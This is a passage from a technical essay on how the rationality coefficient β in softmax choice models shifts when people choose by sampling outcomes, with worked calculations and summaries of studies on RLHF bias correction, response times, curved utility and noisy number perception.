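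Estimating β for each type of feedback would not correct the sampler's errors, because choices about common and rare prizes are both comparisons, so they would share one β. A learner that measured β on an equal mix of the two gambles would get about 1.5. It would then infer gaps of about 0.7 for the common prize and −0.25 for the rare one, both further from the true 0.2 than with a β of 5.2.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if they are designed to do so. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so improving such models is worthwhile even if they never become perfect. This result is less reassuring for the rare prize, where the model is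 far off. The softmax rule with a β of 5.2 predicts 74%, and the true rate is 41%.

### A separate β for each comparison

A newer approach lets β differ between individual comparisons. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a person's choice. The learner then sets

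$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. β is almost 1 for a choice with a D of 20%, about 0.05 at 50%, and about 0.002 at 60%.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and in the simulated feedback the biased answer won three out of four comparisons. They trained a reward model on this feedback, used it to train a small language model, and measured how often the language model gave the correct answer:

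| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4% |
| β of 1 for every comparison | 1.8% |
| β set by the judge | 67.6% |

Lower fixed values of β (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) did about as badly as β = 1, as expected if a constant β only rescales the values. When most comparisons favor the biased answer, every positive β gives that answer the higher value.

The variable β gives the correct quarter of the comparisons more influence than the other three quarters. It always lies between 0 and 1, so it never reverses a choice. This approach requires some people to choose correctly and a judge that can identify them. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed β. For the four kinds on which the judge did little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most one point.

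The judge also had to assess the choice, not just the question. In a smaller experiment with 21 test questions, setting β based on the chosen answer led to 55% correct answers. When the judge considered only whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, 9% were correct, no better than with a fixed β.

This method could correct the sign of the inferred gap for the sampler, but not its size. Suppose the judge trusts the 41% of choices that favor the gamble with the prize of 32 and gives the other 59% a D of 50%. If β is 5.2 for a fully trusted choice, the inferred gap is about 0.6 points, compared with a true gap of 0.2. If D is 60% instead, the same choices give an inferred gap of about 1.2 points.

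The choices alone do not determine even the sign. If the prize were 28 points, the gamble would be worth 0.2 points less than the sure 3, but the sampler would still take it 41% of the time. A judge that always distrusts people who refuse a rare prize would then get the sign wrong. To get it right, the judge would have to compare the expected values itself, which would make the person's choices redundant.

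*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) goes further and gives every feature of an option its own β in each question. A feature the person ignored has a β of zero, so the choice does not affect its inferred value. This could represent a sampler's errors quite well. Someone who never drew the prize effectively chose between 3 points and nothing, so the learner can infer nothing about the prize from their choice. For someone who drew it once in five draws, the prize has twice its proper influence, so its β is 2. But the learner would have to know what the person drew. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot instead uses its questions to direct people's attention to particular features.

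Researchers can also try to change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which people learned about the rule that the learning algorithm assumed they were following, and their choices moved closer to it. Someone who learned to multiply each prize by its probability would no longer need to sample outcomes, at least for gambles with stated probabilities.

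### Adding response times

Choices alone reveal only the product of β and the value gap, but response times can help separate the two. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift diffusion model, in which β depends on how much evidence a person needs before choosing. In the paper's version, β is 2b, where b is the evidence threshold. A cautious person with a small value gap can make the same choices as a hasty person with a large one, but takes longer.

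The main aim is to find the average preference of a group whose members disagree. Suppose b is 1, three quarters of a group prefer answer A with a gap of 0.5, and the rest prefer answer B with a gap of 2. On average, B is better by 0.125. But A still wins 55% of the comparisons, so fitting a softmax rule to all of them would give A the higher value. Response times can show that the minority's preference is stronger, because those people decide faster.

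Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared the estimated trade-off between money and delay with the average of estimates made separately for each person. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their method scored 0.998 and the pooled softmax model about 0.994. Both scores are very high, but the scale measures only the relative importance of money and delay, so the test does not show whether response times recover the size of the value gaps.

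The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that this threshold is 0.5, which amounts to a β of 1 for everyone. In that paper, a learner given only choices cannot adapt to every new kind of person, but one also given response times can.

Response times would help if β changed because people became more or less careful, but not if it changed because the noise grew with the payoffs. If the payoffs, the noise and the threshold are all ten times as large, the choices and response times stay the same, and the learner again infers a gap of 0.2 where the true gap is 2. A person who always draws five outcomes may also take the same time over every choice, however large the gap. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes a way to keep small errors in the response-time model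 from biasing the inferred rewards, but this person would not follow the drift diffusion model at all.

### Fitting the way people choose

The methods so far keep some version of the softmax rule. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead infer people's goals together with how much computation they use. They point out that a softmax rule depends on an action's true value, not on how hard that value is to work out. Someone may prefer a distant exit from a maze but head for a nearer one because the route to the distant one is hard to find. A softmax learner would infer a weaker preference for the distant exit.

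One model assumes that a person runs a search procedure and stops after some number of steps. For each possible number of steps, the learner calculates how likely the observed actions are. It then looks for the goals and the distribution of step counts that best explain all the actions together.

The paper's first test used simulated people who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze. The paper's model predicted 44% of their new moves correctly, compared with 20% for a softmax model. The softmax model's fitted β did not differ significantly between search depths, so it could not measure the simulated people's effort. But the test favored the paper's model, because the simulated people followed exactly the procedure it assumed.

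The advantage was much smaller with real people. In chess, the model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for a model that let a different search parameter vary with the players' ratings. In a game where one player describes a color so that another can pick it out, the model and a softmax version were within one percentage point of each other. The inferred amounts of computation were still informative, since they were larger for stronger chess players and for games with more time per move.

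*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to the choices of language models instead of people. It allows for limited planning, repeated actions and occasional random choices, but represents the remaining errors with a softmax coefficient that does not distinguish between their causes.

Jacob and colleagues count steps of search, not draws of outcomes. But a person who averages draws can also stop after any number of them, so a learner could use the same approach to infer the sample size n. Suppose a gamble offers a 10% chance of a prize whose value the learner does not know, and the person, who draws five outcomes, values it at 32 points. The learner offers different sure amounts as the alternative:

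| Sure amount | Takes gamble | Prize value inferred by softmax, β = 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 9 |
| 3 | 41% | 29 |
| 6 | 41% | 59 |
| 7 | 8% | 65 |

The softmax rule gives a different value for the prize in each row. A learner that models the person as averaging draws can explain all four rows with one value. A rate of 41% matches the chance of drawing the prize at least once in five draws, so n is 5. The rate drops when the sure amount passes 6.4 points, because the average of five draws that include one prize is then less than the sure amount. The prize must therefore be worth five times 6.4, or 32 points. This learner can correct the error in the prize's estimated value, rather than only giving the choices less weight.

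It takes a lot of data, though. With an n of 4, the learner would put the prize at 25.6 points and wrongly conclude that the gamble is worth less than a sure 3. The two sample sizes imply rates of 34% and 41%, and a rate based on 100 choices has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Real people also differ from the ideal sampler: in the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, students took a gamble like this one much less often than their average number of draws would suggest.

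People may also change how they choose as they gain experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning to achieve them. They prove that some methods work under certain assumptions about how the person improves, and that no guarantee is possible in other cases. If the person chooses by sampling, waiting for them to improve would only partly help. With 100 draws, they take the gamble with the prize of 32 points 55% of the time, so the inferred gap has the right sign. But if the learner measures β on the common prize after the same number of draws, it gets 10.5 and infers a gap of only 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

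Even if we know that a person chooses by sampling, we cannot infer from their choices alone which set of payoffs matters more to them, because a sampler makes the same choices when all payoffs are ten times as large. If one dataset contains only choices among snacks and another only choices among apartments, we need further choices that link the two. For example, the person could choose between a better apartment and a sum of money, and between a better snack and a sum of money.

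## What a drifting coefficient shows, and what it cannot show

If β changes between two sets of problems by more than chance allows, people did not follow a single softmax rule based on expected payoffs in both. They may have chosen by sampling, but β can change in the same way if people guess some of the time or value each extra dollar less than the last, so we cannot tell from the change alone what they did.

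### Six ways of choosing

The next table shows how β changes for six kinds of people when the researcher uses expected payoffs as values. The three changes to the choices come from the earlier calculations: multiplying all payoffs by ten, going from two options to eight when one is worth €1 more than the rest, and switching from a gamble with a common prize (4 with probability 0.8) to one with a rare prize (32 with probability 0.1), each against a sure 3. All entries are calculated.

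| How the person chooses | Tenfold payoffs | Eight options instead of two | Rare prize instead of common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax rule with constant β | same | same | same |
| Sampling, fixed n per option | falls to 10% | rises (1.15 to 1.48) | falls (5.2 to −1.8) |
| Sampling, n rises in proportion to stakes | falls to 32% | rises (1.15 to 1.48) | falls (5.2 to −1.8) |
| Sampling, fixed total number of draws | falls to 10% | falls (1.15 to 0.77) | falls (5.2 to −1.8) |
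| Constant share of random choices | falls to 10% | rises (1.15 to 2.27) | same |
| Softmax rule with curved utility | falls to 63% | same | falls below zero |

If n rises in proportion to the stakes, tenfold payoffs multiply the spread by ten but √n by only 3.2, so β falls to 32% of its original value. The other two entries in that row assume that the average payoff determines n. If the size of the prize determined n, the person might draw 40 outcomes instead of five for the prize of 32, and β would be about 1.6 instead of −1.8. A fixed total number of draws matters only when the number of options changes.

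The person in the fifth row picks at random a constant share of the time and otherwise takes the option with the highest expected payoff. Neither the stakes nor the rarity of the prize affects how often they choose each option. To choose the better of two options 76% of the time, the person must pick at random 48% of the time. With eight options, the same person chooses the best one 58% of the time, which gives a β of 2.27.

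In the last row, an amount x has a utility of x to the power 0.8, so doubling an amount less than doubles its utility. Multiplying the payoffs by ten multiplies the gaps in money by ten but the gaps in utility by only 6.3, so β per euro falls to 63% of its original value. Adding copies of the worse option does not change its odds against the better one. The prize of 32 has a utility of 16, which makes the gamble worth 1.6 units of utility, less than the 2.4 units from the sure 3.

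Most of the changes in β appear in more than one row of the table. Four appear in only one: the falls to 32%, 63% and 0.77, and the rise to 2.27. Even these could have other causes. For example, with square-root utility, tenfold payoffs would reduce β to 32%, the same fall as for the sampler whose n rises with the stakes. Someone who guesses more often when there are more options could produce the fall to 0.77. A stable β is also ambiguous, because a sampler's n may have risen enough to keep β constant.

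All three columns together would distinguish sampling with a fixed n from the other five candidates. But there are candidates beyond these six, including the mixed groups from the discussion of stakes, in which everyone follows a softmax rule but some choose much more noisily than others.

### How curvature and β imitate each other

Curved utility causes a further problem when a researcher tries to estimate it along with β. For a gamble that pays X with probability p, against a sure amount C, the softmax rule becomes

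$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta\,\bigl(pX^{\alpha}-C^{\alpha}\bigr)$$

where P is the probability of taking the gamble. If X is in euros, the term in brackets is in euros to the power α, and β is in one over that unit. Two people with different α therefore have βs in different units. Stewart, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2018), in *Psychological parameters have units*, call it "meaningless" to compare the sensitivity of such people.

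Suppose one person has an α of 0.8, another has an α of 1.2, and both have a β of 1 when the researcher records payoffs in euros. If the researcher records the same payoffs in cents, the first person's β becomes 0.025 and the second's becomes 0.004, so the first now seems about six times as consistent as the second.

*Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models* (Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp, 2022) gives an example of two problems in which the choices barely distinguish such people. In the first, gamble A pays 18 with a 37% chance and otherwise 41, and gamble B pays 8 with a 2% chance and otherwise 56. In the second, gamble C pays 27 with a 76% chance and otherwise 47, and gamble D pays 29 with a 12% chance and otherwise 45. A risk-averse person with an α of 0.8 and a β of 0.12 and a risk-seeking person with an α of 1.2 and a β of 0.0188 both pick B 74% of the time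 and D 63% of the time.

Better-chosen problems would separate the two people. Given a choice between a sure 50 and an even chance of 100, the first person would take the gamble 41% of the time and the second 58% (calculated). In simulations, Olschewski and colleagues found that problems of this kind, where the preferred option switches within the plausible range of α, gave more accurate estimates than random problems or commonly used sets.

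The trade-off also appears in real data. Haeffner, Barretto-Garcia and Lopez-Guzman (2024), in *Choice Stochasticity and Cognitive Imprecision Across Value Tasks*, analyzed choices by 42 adults between a sure $5 and various lotteries. When they fitted a softmax rule to differences in utility, α and β correlated at −0.88. When they replaced the differences with logarithms of ratios, which have no unit, the correlation between α and the noise parameter was 0.22 and not significant. A researcher who used the first model might have concluded that risk-seeking people choose more erratically.

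One remedy is to convert each gamble's utility into the sure amount with the same utility, and apply the softmax rule to these amounts. β is then measured per euro again, whatever α is. Olschewski and colleagues compared four ways of standardizing the utility scale and found that these methods reduced the correlation and improved the estimates of choice consistency, but could make the estimates of risk preference worse.

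### Tastes that vary from moment to moment

A person's α may also change from one choice to the next. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, call this preference noise, and call the errors in a softmax rule response noise. If the person makes no other errors, they take the gamble whenever pX^α is greater than C^α. Multiplying X and C by ten multiplies both sides by the same factor, so the choices stay the same and β falls to a tenth.

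A rare prize can also lower β for this person. Suppose α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, a range Bhatia and Loomes use in one of their examples. The person would then take the common-prize gamble a calculated 62% of the time and the rare-prize gamble 43% of the time, compared with 74% and 41% for the five-draw sampler.

Bhatia and Loomes show that a softmax rule fitted to such choices can also misrepresent a person's average taste. They simulated people with both kinds of noise, then fitted a model that included only response noise. In the fitted model, very risk-averse people appeared less risk-averse than they were, and risk-neutral people appeared risk-averse.

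### Noise in the perception of numbers

Khaw, Li and Woodford propose that the noise comes from how people perceive numbers. Someone who glances at a cloud of dots misjudges their number by an amount that grows roughly in proportion to the number. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2020), they argue that people have a similarly rough sense of amounts of money, even when they read them as numerals and could repeat them exactly. The model has three steps:

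1. The person perceives the prize X as a random value from a normal distribution with mean ln X and standard deviation ν, and perceives the sure amount C in the same way.
2. The person estimates each amount from this value and from the amounts they expect to see, whose logarithms have a standard deviation of σ. This pulls the estimates toward typical amounts.
3. The person takes the gamble if p times the estimated prize is greater than the estimated sure amount.

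The probability of taking the gamble is then

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(X/C)-\frac{1}{b}\ln(1/p)}{\sqrt{2}\,\nu}\right),\qquad b=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}$$

Only the ratio of X to C matters, so multiplying both by ten changes nothing. Because b is less than 1, the person is indifferent only when the gamble is better than fair. The model thus explains caution about small gambles without curved utility.

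To test it, Khaw and colleagues gave each of 20 Columbia students several hundred choices between a sure amount and a 58% chance of a larger one. The sure amount ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was one to four times as large. The researchers avoided round numbers so that the students would be less tempted to calculate, and presented each choice several times in random order.

The students took the gamble about equally often at all stakes when the ratio of prize to sure amount was the same, although their choices responded less to the ratio at the highest stakes. Khaw and colleagues fitted their model and a softmax rule with curved utility to three quarters of the data and predicted the remaining quarter, holding out each quarter in turn. With separate parameters for each student, the average log-likelihood of the held-out choices was −677.5 for their model and −688.0 for the softmax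 rule. With shared parameters, the averages were −940.0 and −993.5.

This is good evidence against a constant β, with or without curved utility, at stakes of this size, but it may not extend to much larger amounts. Khaw and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Holt and Laury found more risk aversion when real stakes rose to hundreds of dollars.

The experiment does not favor noisy numbers over sampling, because a sampler with a fixed n is just as insensitive to stakes. The other two columns of the table would not distinguish the two explanations either. If people perceive eight amounts with this kind of noise and take the one that seems largest, β rises from 1.15 to 1.48, just as it does for the sampler with a fixed n. Khaw and colleagues used a ν of 0.07 and a σ of 0.26 to describe one participant in a much older experiment. With those values, a person takes the gamble with the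 common prize 69% of the time and the one with the rare prize 15% of the time, so β falls from 3.9 to −8.7. All of these β values and percentages are calculated.

These figures assume the person knows the probabilities exactly. Khaw and colleagues also describe a version in which people perceive probabilities with noise, which can make small ones seem larger than they are. That would make the rare prize more attractive, and might explain why the students who read descriptions in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment did not avoid it.

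### Choices and stated prices

Researchers can also ask people to price a gamble by stating its certainty equivalent. If people choose a sure €12 over the gamble more often than they price the gamble below €12, their preferences seem to depend on how the question is asked. Many experiments have found such gaps, and people are usually more cautious when choosing than when pricing.

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) proves that stable preferences can produce such gaps. In the paper's model, each person has one true price for a gamble, and both their choices and their stated prices deviate from it at random. If the two kinds of noise have the same distribution, the two shares are equal. If the distributions differ but are both symmetric, one person's shares must lie on the same side of 50% but can still be far apart.

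Suppose a person's true price for a gamble is €10. The noise around that price is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of €4 in choices and €2 in stated prices. The person would choose a sure €12 over the gamble 69% of the time but state a price below €12 in 84% of cases. A softmax rule fitted to the choices gives a β of 0.40 per euro, and one fitted to the preferences implied by the stated prices gives 0.83, even though the person values the gamble the same in both tasks.

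For groups, O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the two shares must also lie on the same side of 50% if true prices are symmetrically distributed and independent of the noise. They tested this on 323 earlier experiments. The shares were on opposite sides in 45% of them, but the difference was too large to attribute to chance in only 20%. A stricter test used data from people who had both made choices and stated prices. Assuming normal distributions, it rejected equal average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. People were more cautious when choosing than when stating prices in about half the groups, and less cautious in the other half.

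O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that each test also depends on its assumptions about noise. Choice by sampling can violate the assumption that this noise is symmetric. If someone draws five outcomes before choosing but ten before stating a price, they choose a sure 3 over the gamble with the rare prize 59% of the time, but state a price below 3 only 35% of the time (calculated). The shares are on opposite sides of 50%, although the person averages draws from the same gamble in both tasks.

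### Tests that separate the causes

The most direct test is to fit each model to some conditions and use it to predict others. Holding out random choices is a weaker test, because a model with a separate β for each condition can pass it without explaining why β changes.

Suppose the five-draw sampler chooses between a sure 3 and each of the two gambles, and a researcher fits four models to these choices. Sampling with an n of 5 reproduces both rates exactly. So does a softmax rule with an α of 0.964 and a β of 6.4, and so does the model of Khaw and colleagues with a ν of 0.063 and a σ of 0.33. A softmax rule without curvature has a best-fitting β of 1.5. The next table shows how often each model predicts that the person will take the gamble in three new conditions (all values are calculated):

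| Model | Common prize, tenfold payoffs | Rare prize, tenfold payoffs | Rare prize raised from 32 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 74% | 41% | 41% |
| Softmax, expected payoffs | 95% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Softmax, curved utility | over 99.9% | 3% | over 99.9% |
| Noisy perception of numbers | 74% | 41% | over 99.9% |

The first two conditions separate sampling from both softmax rules, and the third separates it from noisy perception. People would probably respond to a prize of 100 at least a little, which would count against a strict draw-and-average rule but not against every kind of sampling. The researcher should also add a small share of random choices to each model. Otherwise, a single mistaken choice of a sure 3 over a sure 4 would rule out the sampling model, which gives that choice a probability of zero.

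If people draw small samples, the rate at which they take a gamble should also rise in steps as the prize grows. In the gambles that Khaw and colleagues used, someone who always drew five outcomes would take the gamble 65% of the time whether the prize was 1.7 or 2.4 times the sure amount. A smooth curve fit the students' pooled choices fairly well, but pooling people with different sample sizes would hide the steps. They would be easier to see in each student's repeated choices.

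Another test uses an option that is worse in every state. Option A pays €13 if a coin lands heads and €3 if it lands tails. Option B pays €10 on heads and nothing on tails. Someone who imagines coin tosses and applies each one to both options will never choose B. The researcher can then swap B's payoffs, so that it pays €10 on tails and nothing on heads. The expected values and the chances of each payoff stay the same.

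| How the person chooses | Picks B, original payoffs | Picks B, swapped payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Five imagined tosses, applied to both options | 0% | 19% |
| Five separate draws for each option | 17% | 17% |
| Softmax, β = 0.52 per euro | 17% | 17% |
| Preference noise only | 0% | 0% |

If the researcher had already estimated n as 5 from other choices, a result of 0% followed by 19% would be hard to explain without shared draws. An increase alone would be weaker evidence, because people may notice more easily that B is worse when it loses on both sides of the coin. According to Bhatia and Loomes, people sometimes choose obviously worse options, which preference noise alone predicts they would never do, but they do so less often than response noise alone predicts. They conclude that models need both kinds of noise.

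Repeated choices can show whether the variation lies within people or between them. Suppose 74% of a group take a gamble. If everyone samples afresh each time with the same n, a person asked twice gives the same answer 61% of the time. If 74% of people always take the gamble and the rest never do, everyone gives the same answer twice. Olschewski and colleagues put the average agreement in experiments at about 75% to 85%, but that average covers both easy and hard problems. Comparing problems can also help distinguish sampling from guessing. A sampler contradicts themselves less often when the value gap is large relative to the spread, whereas someone who guesses a constant share of the time does so equally often in easy and hard problems.

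Response times help to distinguish the kinds of sampling, provided each draw takes about the same time. When the number of options rises from two to eight, a person who takes 12 draws from each option goes from 24 draws to 96, while a person who always takes 24 in total still takes 24. If the number of draws rises in proportion to the stakes, multiplying the payoffs by ten should make the sampling take ten times as long. Response times also include the time people spend reading the options, so experimenters should measure reading time separately, for example by asking people to find the largest prize on the screen without choosing.
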